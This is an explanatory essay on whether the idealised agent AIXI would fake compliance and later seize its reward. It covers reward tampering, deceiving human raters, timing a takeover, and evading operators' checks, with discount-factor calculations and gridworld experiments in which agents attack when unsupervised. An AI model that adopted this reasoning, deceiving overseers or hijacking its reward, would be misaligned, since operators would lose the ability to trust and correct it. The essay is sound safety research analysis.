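A small calculation shows why an agent might wait even when attempting a takeover already looks worthwhile. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.8 in every step for doing its task. If a takeover succeeds, it receives 1 in every step after that. If a takeover fails, the operators switch the agent off and it receives 0 forever. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

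A reward of 1 in every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Complying forever is therefore worth 80. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth 100p, because failure contributes nothing. If the agent estimates p at 85 per cent, an immediate attempt is worth 85, which is more than complying forever.

But suppose it expects the odds to reach 99 per cent in ten steps, perhaps because the operators are about to connect it to more machines. It can comply until then and make its attempt afterwards:

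$$0.8\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99}+0.99^{10}\cdot 0.99\cdot 100\approx 7.6+89.5=97.2$$

The first term is the reward for ten steps of honest work, and the second is the later attempt, discounted by ten steps. Because 97.2 is more than 85, the agent waits. It would wait even if the ten steps gave no reward, since 89.5 is more than 85. With the reward for honest work, it would wait up to 132 steps for this improvement in its odds. AIXI's equation makes this comparison automatically, as it did with the two-move plans in the earlier example.

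The agent would wait at most five more steps to raise its chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, because each extra step of compliance gives a reward of 0.8, while control would probably give 1. If its chance is below 80 per cent, an immediate attempt is worth less than complying forever, so the agent has no reason to make it.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Odds now | Odds in ten steps | γ | Comply forever | Attempt now | Attempt in ten steps | Best choice |
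|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99% | 0.99 | 80 | 85 | 97.2 | Wait, then attempt |
| 50% | 99% | 0.99 | 80 | 50 | 97.2 | Wait, then attempt |
| 50% | 50% | 0.99 | 80 | 50 | 52.9 | Comply |
| 85% | 60% | 0.99 | 80 | 85 | 61.9 | Attempt now |
| 75% | 60% | 0.99 | 80 | 75 | 61.9 | Comply |
| 85% | 99% | 0.8 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.10 | Attempt now |

When the agent expects its odds of success to fall from 85 to 60 per cent, it acts at once. Operators who announce that they will install a better lock next week may therefore prompt an earlier attempt. If the odds start at only 75 per cent, the same announcement does no harm, because the agent prefers to comply with or without the new lock. The operators would have to know the agent's estimate of its odds to tell which situation they were in.

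A short horizon can also make the agent attack sooner. With a discount factor of 0.8, it gives most weight to the next five steps, so it gains little by waiting ten steps for better odds, and it attacks now. In this example, it attacks immediately if the discount factor is below about 0.875. An agent with a fixed switch-off date and no discounting behaves similarly. It waits if it has 14 or more steps left and attacks immediately if it has 13.

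These figures assume that a takeover happens in a single step. If the agent has to spend five steps preparing without reward, a short horizon has the opposite effect. Even with a 99 per cent chance of success, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.958 prefers to keep doing its task, because it values the reward it would lose while preparing more than the distant gain. The steeply discounting variant that Yudkowsky remembered could be safe for this reason, provided it had no quick way to improve its reward.

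The agent's choice also depends on the penalty for failure. Suppose that after a failed attempt the operators only withhold reward for ten steps and then put the agent back to work. An immediate attempt is then better for the agent than complying forever if its chance of success is above about 28 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when failure is final. A mild penalty therefore encourages attempts that are likely to fail, which the operators would probably notice. If failure is final, the agent has a reason to wait until it is nearly sure to succeed.

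The agent has less to lose from attempting a takeover if complying is also risky. Suppose the operators have a one per cent chance of scrapping an obedient agent after each step, and a takeover would remove that risk. Complying forever is then worth about 40, so a takeover is worth attempting if its chance of success is just over 40 per cent. Rewarding the agent more for its task has the reverse effect. With a reward of 0.99 a step and no risk of being scrapped, it would need a chance of success above 99 per cent. However, operators who give nearly full reward for everything can no longer show the agent which work is better.

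Hutter's comparison with hard drugs implies that the agent's control over its reward wouldn't last. If a takeover were certain to succeed but gave a reward of 1 per step for only 20 steps and nothing afterwards, it would be worth about 18, so the agent would keep working, which is worth 80. Control would have to last at least 161 steps for a takeover to be worth more than working. Much of the disagreement between Hutter and Yudkowsky is therefore about whether an agent that seized its reward could protect it for long enough.

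### What a good record can establish

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities. Suppose the operators initially think it equally likely that their agent will never harm anyone and that it is waiting for a better opportunity to do so. Both hypotheses predict good behaviour in the meantime, so the operators should still think them equally likely after a thousand days of good behaviour.

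Good behaviour is evidence against some dangerous agents. Suppose the operators also consider a clumsy agent that has a ten per cent chance each day of making an attempt they would notice. They give each of the three possibilities a probability of one third. After 100 quiet days, the probability that the agent is clumsy has fallen to about 0.001 per cent, and the probabilities that it is benign or patient have each risen to almost exactly 50 per cent. The chance that the agent is dangerous has fallen from 67 to 50 per cent, but the chance that it is dangerous and patient has risen. Another thousand quiet days would barely change these probabilities.

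If a safe agent and one waiting for a chance to do harm would both behave well, good behaviour can't show which kind an agent is. Critics find this troubling, because it seems that no amount of testing could clear an AI of suspicion, and that a system already in use might be waiting. A test can tell the two kinds apart only if they would behave differently in it, for example because it presents an opportunity that a waiting agent would take. Before testing an unfamiliar machine, people have to judge how likely each possibility is from what they know about how it was built.

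AIXI's definition specifies what it maximises, and the equation contains no term for people's welfare, so people don't have to infer from its behaviour whether it values their welfare for its own sake. But they don't know how likely it currently thinks it would be to succeed if it acted against them, and a record of harmless behaviour is little evidence of that. An agent that puts its chance of success at 5 per cent and one that expects its chance to reach 99 per cent next week may do the same work today.

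### One policy before and after

AIXI's policy and aim stay the same throughout, although the word "turn" suggests that something in the agent changes. A chess program likewise keeps the same aim when it makes quiet moves for half an hour and then sacrifices its queen. In the main example above, AIXI's policy is to work honestly if the new machines haven't arrived and to take over if they have. The equation determines both parts of this policy before the first cycle begins.

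Experience only changes which hypotheses AIXI favours, as *The Problem with AIXI* describes. In most practical reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards adjust the agent's internal parameters, which changes its habits. AIXI has no such parameters. If its operators reward it a thousand times for telling the truth, it learns that telling the truth has earned reward in those circumstances. It doesn't come to value truth for its own sake, and it will lie in the first situation where it expects lying to earn more reward.

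## Would AIXI learn that taking over its reward pays better than earning it?

AIXI will plan to take over its reward only if the programs it weights most heavily predict that a takeover would yield more reward than doing the task. For this to happen, such a plan must exist, and AIXI must come to believe that it does from its own percepts. Work from 2011 showed what AIXI would do if it held that belief, and a 2022 paper argued that AIXI would acquire the belief by experiment.

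### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), place a "delusion box" between an agent and its world. Every percept passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. Each action consists of a command to the world and a program for the box, and the program can rewrite the next percept before it reaches the agent. In a real laboratory, the box might be a strip of tape over a camera, or access to the computer that logs the reward.

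They then compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things. The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is an example, programs the box to report a reward of 1 in every step. Suppose it gives probability P to the existence of the box and expects an average reward of r̄ if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the full reward in any world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

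$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

This means a belief of about 83 per cent when the average reward is 0.8. The figure falls to 67 per cent when the average is 0.5, because an agent that earns less has less to lose.

The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to meet some condition once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the honest route takes ten steps and three faked observations from the box would also meet the condition, the agent uses the box as soon as it thinks the box has more than a 1/128 chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each percept it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to feed itself predictable percepts.

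Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as possible, and constant use would replace its view of the world with the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the best design for a general AI. Such an agent isn't obviously kind, though, since it values only knowledge and has no more concern for people than AIXI has.

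AIXI would also still observe its surroundings accurately after taking over its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to falsify what they observe, so they can't see what is really happening. The reward-seeking agent changes one number and leaves the camera image alone, so it could still see a technician coming through the door.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results and prove them only where they could find a proof. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists, but Orseau had shown that AIXI may stop exploring too early to find something like it.

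### Replacing the people who give the reward

The delusion box is private and using it harms nobody, but rewards for useful work usually come from people. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) summarises Daniel Dewey's 2011 result that AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify whatever parts of their environment generate their rewards. If human users give the rewards, the agent will seek to replace those users with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably.

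A mechanism, such as a switch soldered shut, would be more reliable than people, who go home at night, disagree with one another and withhold reward when the work is poor. The operators' judgement makes the reward useful to them, but it is also the main reason that some of AIXI's rewards fall below 1. "Replacing" the users needn't mean killing them, since a short piece of wire might be enough to bypass them.

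An agent might also tamper with its reward by altering the program that computes it, feeding that program false inputs, or corrupting the human feedback that engineers use to train the program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter co-wrote, observes that people can see how such tampering would raise the reward, and finds no reason in principle why an advanced learner couldn't see it too. This argument shows only that a learner could make the discovery, not that it is likely to.

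### Two explanations for the same rewards

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined how likely this is. Cohen and Hutter explained the main idea for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The assumption is generous because the box gives the operators a perfect way to judge the agent's work.

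Every reward so far has matched both the number on the display and the number that reached the camera. Past percepts therefore favour neither the hypothesis that reward tracks the state of the world nor the hypothesis that it tracks the signal received. The two will keep predicting the same rewards for as long as the camera has a clear view.

Suppose the display shows 0.6, and the agent covers the lens with a slip of paper that has a 1 written on it. The world hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1, so AIXI permanently discards every program that predicted 0.6.

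An outsider could have foreseen the result, because AIXI's reward is by definition the number that arrives on its input channel. Whenever an experiment makes that number differ from the state of the world it is meant to report, the agent's reward follows the number. Operators therefore can't correct the agent's belief by giving more accurate rewards. They can prevent the number and the world from differing, or ensure that the agent would lose a lot of reward by separating them.

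With a human teacher, there are more steps between the work and the reward. The teacher looks at the work, forms an opinion and presses a button, which sends a current down a wire to a computer. Reward might depend on any of these steps. AIXI could test the earliest one by reporting a job as finished when it isn't. If the teacher believes the report and presses the button, AIXI drops the programs in which only finished work earns reward, and those that remain include many in which persuading the teacher is enough. Learning to deceive the teacher is thus the same sort of discovery as learning to rewire the button, made at an earlier step.

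### The six premises

The argument in the 2022 paper has six premises, and Cohen defends each of them in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The premises are about advanced agents in general, and some of them are true of AIXI by definition.

1. *The agent generates hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person does.* AIXI considers every program, so this holds. Some critics reply that a trained system might collect reward without ever thinking about where it comes from. Cohen's answer is that a system which has to master unfamiliar video games, with only 50 plays of each, must work out what produces the score. AIXI maximises reward explicitly, so it isn't affected by that dispute.
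2. *The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.* AIXI's equation includes the value of information, so this holds too.
3. *The agent has no large initial bias against the signal hypothesis.* For AIXI, this depends on how long the competing programs are.
4. *An experiment to tell the hypotheses apart is possible and costs little under both.* This depends on the laboratory.
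5. *If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.* An AIXI that can only mark squares on a noughts-and-crosses board may have no route to its reward channel. One that converses with people has a great many possible routes.
6. *An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won.* AIXI plans better than its operators once it has the facts, but it may be in a game that it has no means of winning.

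Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that an agent that plans over the long term would cause everyone to die if all six premises hold for it. The last two premises are about whether it could carry out a takeover. Whether AIXI learns that a takeover would pay off depends mainly on the bias in its prior and how much reward it expects to lose by running the experiment.

Cohen concedes that the bias can be huge. An agent that has only seen chessboards can explain its rewards with a program for chess in which winning gives a reward of 1. The rival program has to describe the Earth, a computer simulating chess, and the memory cell that records who won. Such an agent is benign because it is ignorant, like the AIXI that received only a few bits per move from a chess interface.

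Useful work usually requires more contact with the world, which mostly removes the extra length. A program that predicts AIXI's camera images already has to model the room, the light and the lens. It needs only a few more instructions to read the reward from the picture, and perhaps at least as many to read it from the display behind the paper. Cohen adds that dismissing the signal hypothesis out of hand would be dogmatic, and that such an agent would probably dismiss many other reasonable ideas and perform badly. The argument is plausible for AIXI in a well-observed room, but nobody has calculated the difference in program length for a realistic case.

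### What a test is worth

In the earlier example of an agent deciding when to attempt a takeover, doing the task forever was worth 80 units of discounted reward and lasting control was worth 100, or 20 more. Suppose a test reduces the agent's discounted reward by 1 unit, a little more than the reward for one step of work, and that the agent goes back to work if the test fails. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the signal hypothesis being true and to its then being able to gain control. Testing is worth 80 + 20p − 1, so it beats working when p exceeds 1/20.

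An agent can thus run the experiment even if it is 94 per cent confident that only honest work brings reward. It may also decline to run it despite being fairly confident of the signal hypothesis. If it thinks the hypothesis is 50 per cent likely but sees only an 8 per cent chance of ever getting control, p is 4 per cent, which is too low to justify the experiment.

AIXI's prior bases these probabilities on program length. Suppose only the two hypotheses remain, and control is certain to follow if the signal hypothesis is true. AIXI then runs the test if the signal hypothesis needs 4 more bits than its rival, which gives it a probability of 1/17, but not if it needs 5 more, which lowers the probability to 1/33.

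A longer horizon makes up for a larger bias. If AIXI doesn't discount, and control would raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 in each of its N remaining cycles, a test that costs 1 unit is worthwhile when

$$N>5\,(1+2^{d})$$

A bias of 10 bits requires about 5,125 remaining cycles, which is less than four minutes at 25 cycles a second. A bias of 30 bits requires almost seven years, and one of 100 bits requires many times the age of the universe. Each additional bit roughly doubles the number of remaining cycles required, so a large bias can prevent the test altogether, though a moderate one does not delay it for a long-lived agent.

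Operators have more influence over how much the agent stands to lose by testing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they notice the test and switch the agent off for good. Testing is then worth 0.9 × (80 + 20p) − 1, so the agent gains by testing only if p exceeds one half. Cohen doubts that operators could block every experiment that puts little reward at risk, since an extremely advanced agent would search a vast number of possibilities for one they had overlooked. His doubt is reasonable for an agent with many kinds of action, but applying it to an AIXI with a single text channel requires an argument specific to that channel.

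AIXI might get the evidence by accident, without having to give up reward for it. A moth could land on the lens, or a loose cable could send a reward of 1 after a bad day's work. Either event would provide the same evidence as the slip of paper, unless it had another explanation under the surviving programs.

### Hutter's answers

Hutter raised several of these issues in 2012, as "social questions" about a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. He thought many of the answers would depend on the robot's upbringing. He was sure that AIXI would listen to a teacher and learn faster as a result, and he believed that even a crude teacher would be enough if the rewards tended in the right direction. He also asked whether AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He kept to his earlier view and answered "likely no", because the long-term reward would be small, but referred readers to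 Ring and Orseau for a different view. He listed manipulating or threatening the teacher too, but didn't say whether AIXI would do either.

Training can change what AIXI believes about tampering, though not its aim. Suppose its teachers let the young robot reach for the reward cable while it is still clumsy, and withhold reward for an hour each time. AIXI might come to favour a program in which touching the cable never brings reward. Another program, in which touching the cable fails only when a teacher is watching, fits the same history but may be longer. AIXI could then leave the cable alone for life, because it would expect another attempt to fail and lose it more reward. But its good behaviour would rest on a false belief, which an accident or a paragraph in a manual could correct.

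In a 1950s experiment, rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains, and they pressed it even when this meant going without food. Researchers often call reward hijacking "wireheading" after experiments like this one. As the reply about drugs suggests, an agent that behaved like these rats would get a poor bargain. With 1,000 steps left and no discounting, honest work at 0.8 a step earns 800. If the robot sets its reward to 1 and lets its battery run down after 100 steps, it collects only 100.

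However, AIXI also considers setting its reward to 1 and continuing to charge its battery, a plan worth 1,000. Hijacking the reward doesn't stop it from charging. Nor does it impair Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent the way a drug can damage a person's judgement and health. The agent also has more time for maintenance than before, since its reward no longer depends on the task.

Hutter's answer holds when AIXI can't keep control of its reward for long, as in the earlier example, where the takeover produced reward for only 20 steps. Operators who check the reward log every evening might keep a takeover that short. But then "likely no" is a prediction about how well people will guard the reward channel, and it could change as the agent gains equipment. It doesn't show that AIXI would prefer to earn its reward if it could keep control.

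Hutter's later work is more pessimistic. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (2016), written with Tom Everitt, starts from the claim that reinforcement-learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. Hutter and Cohen wrote in their 2022 article in The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

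### Leaving, sitting idle or standing guard

That conclusion holds only if hijacking the reward harms people, which some participants in the 2013 online debate about AIXI-like machines doubted. Besides the escape by spaceship, they suggested that a machine with a secure reward would gain nothing by starting a fight and might even keep doing what people asked. They also suggested that a small device with a good battery would be safer drifting between galaxies than anywhere near a rival.

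Others replied that people who had built one such machine could build a second, which might threaten the first. A battery also runs out, and a machine that controlled more matter and energy could keep its reward going for longer, so it would have a use for everything within reach, including whatever people needed to live. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument. The agent in their example always tries to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1, and it can always use more energy to reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. They expect it to compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

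With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward that is already 1 per step, control is worth about 91 to an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it at each step. At 1 in 10,000 it is worth 99.0, and at 1 in 100,000 it is worth 99.9, out of a maximum of 100. The improvements shrink quickly but never reach zero. A person would stop at some point because there are other things to do, but AIXI's reward stays at 1 however it spends its time, so it would take even the last tenth of a unit if it could get it without added risk.

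Fighting people adds risk, which is the best argument for leaving or lying low. Suppose an attempt to subdue everyone has a 5 per cent chance of ending in the agent's destruction and otherwise makes its control permanent, while a quiet departure is certain to succeed but leaves a 1 in 10,000 risk of destruction at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attempt is worth 95 and departure is worth 99, so the agent leaves. If the discount factor is 0.9999, however, the attempt is worth 9,500 and departure only about 5,000, so the agent fights. With these risks, the preference switches once the agent's effective horizon passes about 527 steps.

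For an agent with a very long horizon, a small permanent danger is therefore worse than a larger danger faced only once. Ring and Orseau mention the same options for their goal-seeking agent, which might look for a safe place to use its delusion box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The further ahead AIXI counts reward, the weaker the case for hiding, unless hiding is almost perfectly safe. An AIXI with a fixed last cycle m has to guard its reward only until then, but m could be decades away.

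Sitting idle near people is less stable than leaving. Operators will open up an expensive machine that stops working, so an agent that valued its reward would have a motive to keep working as cover while it lacked the means to stop them. The operators might benefit for years from an agent that had already hijacked its reward but still did its job, for as long as doing the job was the easiest way to protect that reward.

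Like the escape by spaceship, almost every lasting way of hijacking the reward involves taking something that people didn't hand over, so it isn't benign. The claim that everyone dies is much stronger, because it requires a long horizon, a world in which people remain a threat or a resource, and an agent strong enough to defeat them.

### Reward as a signal

In an online discussion in 2026, a critic objected to the problem that AIXI is defined to solve. People who train AI systems use reward to signal the behaviour they want, but AIXI is defined to maximise reward without regard to what it is meant to signal. The critic was therefore not surprised that learners defined this way end up ignoring what the operators were trying to tell them, however carefully the operators choose the rewards.

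The objection limits what we can conclude from AIXI about other machines, but it doesn't make AIXI any safer, because AIXI is the agent that solves the problem as stated. The critic pointed out that developers have settled on training their systems first on large bodies of data, then with rewards given over short episodes through a fairly secure channel. They keep using these methods partly because the reward still works as a signal, and they would have reason to resist any change that stopped it working. Supporters of the AIXI approach believe that agents which keep learning over long horizons will resemble AIXI more as they grow more powerful, though they accept that this claim needs a more rigorous argument.

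Several proposals redesign the agent to give it the purpose that AIXI lacks. Dewey suggested "value learners", which start out unsure what to maximise and treat their percepts as evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 design treats the reward as such evidence, and limits the agent's actions so that it has no incentive to corrupt the evidence. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe Hibbard's 2012 result that an agent can avoid the problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and values states of the world as its own model represents them. Such agents would gain nothing by covering the camera with a slip of paper, because they would know that the number on it is not evidence of how good the world is.

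Cohen doubts that changing the kind of signal is enough. An agent learning what people want still has to learn it through some physical channel, whether that carries rewards, demonstrations or corrections. One of its hypotheses will be that its goal is to control what comes through the channel, and the past data fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the intended one. The critic replied that people also know their senses are physical, and still manage to learn what others want. The critic saw no reason to rank an assistant's hypotheses by analogy with AIXI, which was never a solution to the assistant's problem, and asked for a worked example of a series of agents, each better than the last at learning what people want, in which the final one becomes as indifferent to the signal's meaning as AIXI is.

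## Would AIXI reveal its aims before it could carry them out?

In a treacherous turn, an agent hides a harmful plan until the plan can succeed. AI developer Ben Goertzel doubts that a young machine could do this. He expects an AI with bad values to do something obviously wrong while it is still weak, so that people can shut it down or reprogram it. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) calls this the "sordid stumble". Whether AIXI would stumble depends largely on whether it first learns that it could gain by tampering with its reward or that people punish agents they catch tampering.

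### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel disputes one stage of Bostrom's scenario. In that stage, as Baum and colleagues describe it, an AI of middling intelligence realises that its values differ from people's, foresees that they would reprogram it if they knew, and finds that it can pretend to share their values. Goertzel objects that the AI would have to keep a growing set of lies consistent in front of people who are cleverer than it and control its surroundings. He thinks it would probably misbehave before it had learned that people object to the behaviour or how to fake better behaviour.

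In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, Goertzel adds that a learner with little computing power to spare would find it easier to have human values than to fake them, just as people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He calls this thesis weakly justified so far and accepts that it may fit some designs better than others. In 2015 he conceded that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, though he saw no reason to think it especially likely. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, he suggests studying the question with AIs well below human level.

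The disagreement affects how much a quiet start should reassure people. Suppose a machine has an even chance of being harmful. A quiet first month lowers that chance to 9 per cent if nine in ten harmful machines would give themselves away in that time, but only to 47 per cent if one in ten would. The share that give themselves away also depends on how closely people are watching, because, as Baum and colleagues point out, a clumsy deceiver can succeed when nobody is looking hard.

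### How much of the objection applies to AIXI

The claim that having values is easier than faking them doesn't apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computation and can't adopt new values. Goertzel would agree, since he thinks AIXI is too unrealistic for us to learn much from it about the machines people will build.

His essay also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore, another critic of Bostrom. Suppose people ask an AI to make them happy, and it puts them all on dopamine drips even though it knows they meant something else. Loosemore argues that such an AI would have disregarded what people meant all along. For example, it might have written a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one, and its makers would have scrapped it long before it became dangerous.

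AIXI would pass these early tests. It would put the red block on the green one because that earns reward and writing a sonnet doesn't. Understanding what people mean helps it predict what they will reward, so it may follow their intentions very closely for as long as they control the reward. The dopamine drips, or a wire across the reward button, would be consistent with all its earlier behavior.

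Goertzel's point about lies applies in part. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can check a lie against its entire history and would never contradict itself through carelessness. But it can't check the lie against facts it has never observed. Suppose it falsely reports that it has sorted a crate of parts, and the report agrees with everything its own camera has shown. If the operators have a second camera above the crate, and nothing in AIXI's history suggests that this camera exists, they will catch the lie at once.

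### Learning about punishment

Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* lists several questions on which the dispute depends, including how common deception is and how hard it is to give a machine human values. The question about values is already settled for AIXI, because its equation fixes what it maximises. It is still unclear how AIXI would find out that people punish tampering. The operators will see at least one attempt if AIXI can learn this only by being punished, but they may see none if it can infer it from other evidence.

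AIXI doesn't need to practise an action if the programs it favours correctly predict the results, but early on they may not. Suppose it finds an unlocked file that sets its reward, and two programs fit its history equally well. In one, nobody checks the file, while in the other, the operators check it and permanently switch off any agent that has changed it. As in the earlier examples, honest work is worth 80 and lasting control is worth 100.

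If the program with the checks is three bits longer, AIXI gives it a probability of 1/9. Changing the file is then worth about 89, so AIXI changes it. If the operators check, they discover the attempt and switch AIXI off. This is the stumble Goertzel predicts, even though AIXI reasoned perfectly.

Suppose that before it finds the file, AIXI reads about a laboratory that scrapped a cheating machine, and that this text is 32 times as likely under the program with the checks. The odds shift from 8 to 1 against that program to 4 to 1 in its favour. Changing the file is now worth only 20, so AIXI leaves it alone and does its work. The operators see nothing unusual, and AIXI can still take over later if it finds a safer way.

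The data therefore matter more than the agent's intelligence. Books in a library are likely to describe reward systems together with the people who guard them. A robot with one camera might notice the reward cable long before it saw anybody punish anything. Nobody has calculated whether an agent in a realistic laboratory would be more likely to learn about the reward system or about punishment first, and the answer could vary between laboratories.

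### Agents that try everything

Some agents would keep experimenting however often people punished them, because strong asymptotic optimality requires them to do nearly as well as they still can in every computable world. Suppose such an agent has pulled its reward cable 50 times and lost reward each time. Some computable world matches the real one so far, but in it the 51st pull will bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that never pulled the cable again would fail in that world. The same reasoning applies after every later pull, so the agent can never permanently stop pulling the cable.

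Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. They prove it for any computable way of acting, over any fixed number of steps, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If each try carries at least a fixed probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

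The paper's main theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes "inaccessible", meaning the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed probability. An agent that can no longer destroy itself counts as incapacitated. The paper compares it to a patient in a mental hospital where even pens are forbidden, since a person with normal freedom always has some way to come to harm. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents whose shortfall in expected reward only has to approach zero on average.

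The proof assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches that of maximum reward forever. A takeover that secured full reward with no remaining risk would break this assumption. The conclusions still hold in such a world for the asymptotically optimal agents researchers have designed so far, because those agents keep trying everything.

We can apply the theorem to the event "the operators catch the agent tampering". An agent that explores as thoroughly as the theorem requires will either be caught or reach a point where it no longer has a real chance of being caught. It might reach that point because the operators have secured everything worth tampering with, or because it has got rid of the operators. The theorem gives no time limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the operators will catch the agent before it takes over.

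The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable to stop. As a child, one of them was bothered that he could never find out whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he didn't jump. Similar restraint could keep AIXI from destroying itself, but AIXI might then never make the reckless attempt that would warn its operators.

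### The shopkeeper and the bow

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a toy model of the treacherous turn based on a Legend of Zelda video game. The agent, Link, wants hearts. A shopkeeper wants crystals and has a machine that produces hearts. He gives Link hearts for putting crystals in a hole. Link could operate the machine himself, so the shopkeeper surrounds it with ice. A bow somewhere on the map can break ice, and Link needs it to reach some of the crystals. But the bow can also kill the shopkeeper, whose only other defence is a switch that kills Link and makes him lose hearts.

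Michaël Trazzi implemented the model as a program in 2018 and described it in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, Link has a bow that kills the shopkeeper half the time. He then gets a "bow of light" that never misses. He gains 1 point for a heart, loses 10 if he shoots at the shopkeeper and misses, and loses 100 if he touches the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive. He loses 0.1 for most other actions.

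Given these numbers, Link does better if he waits for the bow of light before killing the shopkeeper. With the weak bow, he misses once on average before he hits, so he loses about 10 points per killing. Each killing gains him only one heart, because the map resets after every heart. With the bow of light, he loses almost no points by killing.

Trazzi used Q-learning, a simple method that continually updates an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. Over the first 1,000 episodes, Link learned to deliver crystals and gradually discovered that he could kill the shopkeeper. After 2,000 episodes, he delivered crystals for the first half of each episode, then killed the shopkeeper and used the machine, although nobody had trained the two behaviours separately.

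The trained agent behaves as Bostrom describes, but its training looks more like Goertzel's prediction. Link repeatedly attacked too early, in plain view, and learned from the punishment. A commenter on Trazzi's post made this objection, and Trazzi agreed that Link had neither modelled the shopkeeper nor concealed anything. He added that an agent would need to get the knowledge from another source, such as books, to predict the punishment without suffering it. Another commenter suggested treating the first 1,999 episodes as taking place in Link's mind, with only the last one real. This fairly describes AIXI once it has an accurate model, but an AIXI with a poor model would be practising in a simulation that doesn't match the real world.

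In *AI Risk Demos*, the writer Gwern contrasts the two kinds of learner. He starts from an earlier model of Armstrong's, in which an agent on a small grid is rewarded for pushing one block into a hole. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the game after the first block. The agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera with one block and then pushing several others into the hole. DQN, a trial-and-error learner that uses a neural network, found this trick after perhaps 100,000 trials. Gwern worried that such a demonstration would reassure people by suggesting that someone would always notice in time.

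A planner that searched through a model of the grid could find the trick without trying it first. In a version with a human supervisor on the grid, Gwern expects a planner whose model leaves out the supervisor's role to look safe and useful, then change abruptly when it gets a better model. He expects a similar change if a planner searches 10,000 possibilities instead of 1,000. AIXI always searches every possibility, so only a change in its model could cause such a switch. Gwern reports no results from running such a planner.

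Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well Trazzi's result holds up. Because his agent had memorised one sequence of moves and failed completely if it started from a different square, they randomised the positions of Link and several objects. They also gave treachery a higher reward than honest work whenever Link had the bow of light, and trained neural networks with PPO, a standard method.

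No treacherous turn emerged. Once an agent had learned to deliver crystals, it stopped exploring and kept delivering them, even when it had a strong bow and a more rewarding alternative. Ashcraft and colleagues then set out to produce the behaviour deliberately. They trained agents in two kinds of world at once, one that rewarded only deliveries and one that supplied the bow of light and rewarded only treachery. In a variant, Link started only from squares where treachery earned more reward. They also trained a network to imitate a scripted traitor. The table gives the share of 100 test episodes in which each agent refrained from attacking without the bow of light and attacked with it.

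| Agent | No bow of light | Bow of light from the start | Bow of light arrives midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in both worlds | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| The same, with restricted starting squares | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Trained to imitate the script | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| The script itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a second test, an agent could take a forbidden shortcut, but lost reward for doing so only when a supervisor was present. When the supervisor was present in half the training episodes, the agent learned to take the shortcut only in his absence, and it made no errors. Ashcraft and colleagues again classify this as planted behaviour, because training had rewarded the shortcut in the same situation where the agent later took it.

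The treacherous turn arose by itself in Trazzi's small, unchanging world, after many failed attacks, but not in the more varied one, where it had to be trained in. The 2025 result supports the view that trial-and-error learners can settle into honest work and stay there, but it is weak evidence about AIXI, which doesn't have to find the better strategy by chance. If AIXI had seen arrows break ice and knock down other targets, it might predict what they would do to a shopkeeper. None of these experiments tested the case that Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about, in which an agent learns a model of its supervisor and turns at the first good opportunity.

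### What an early failure would teach the operators

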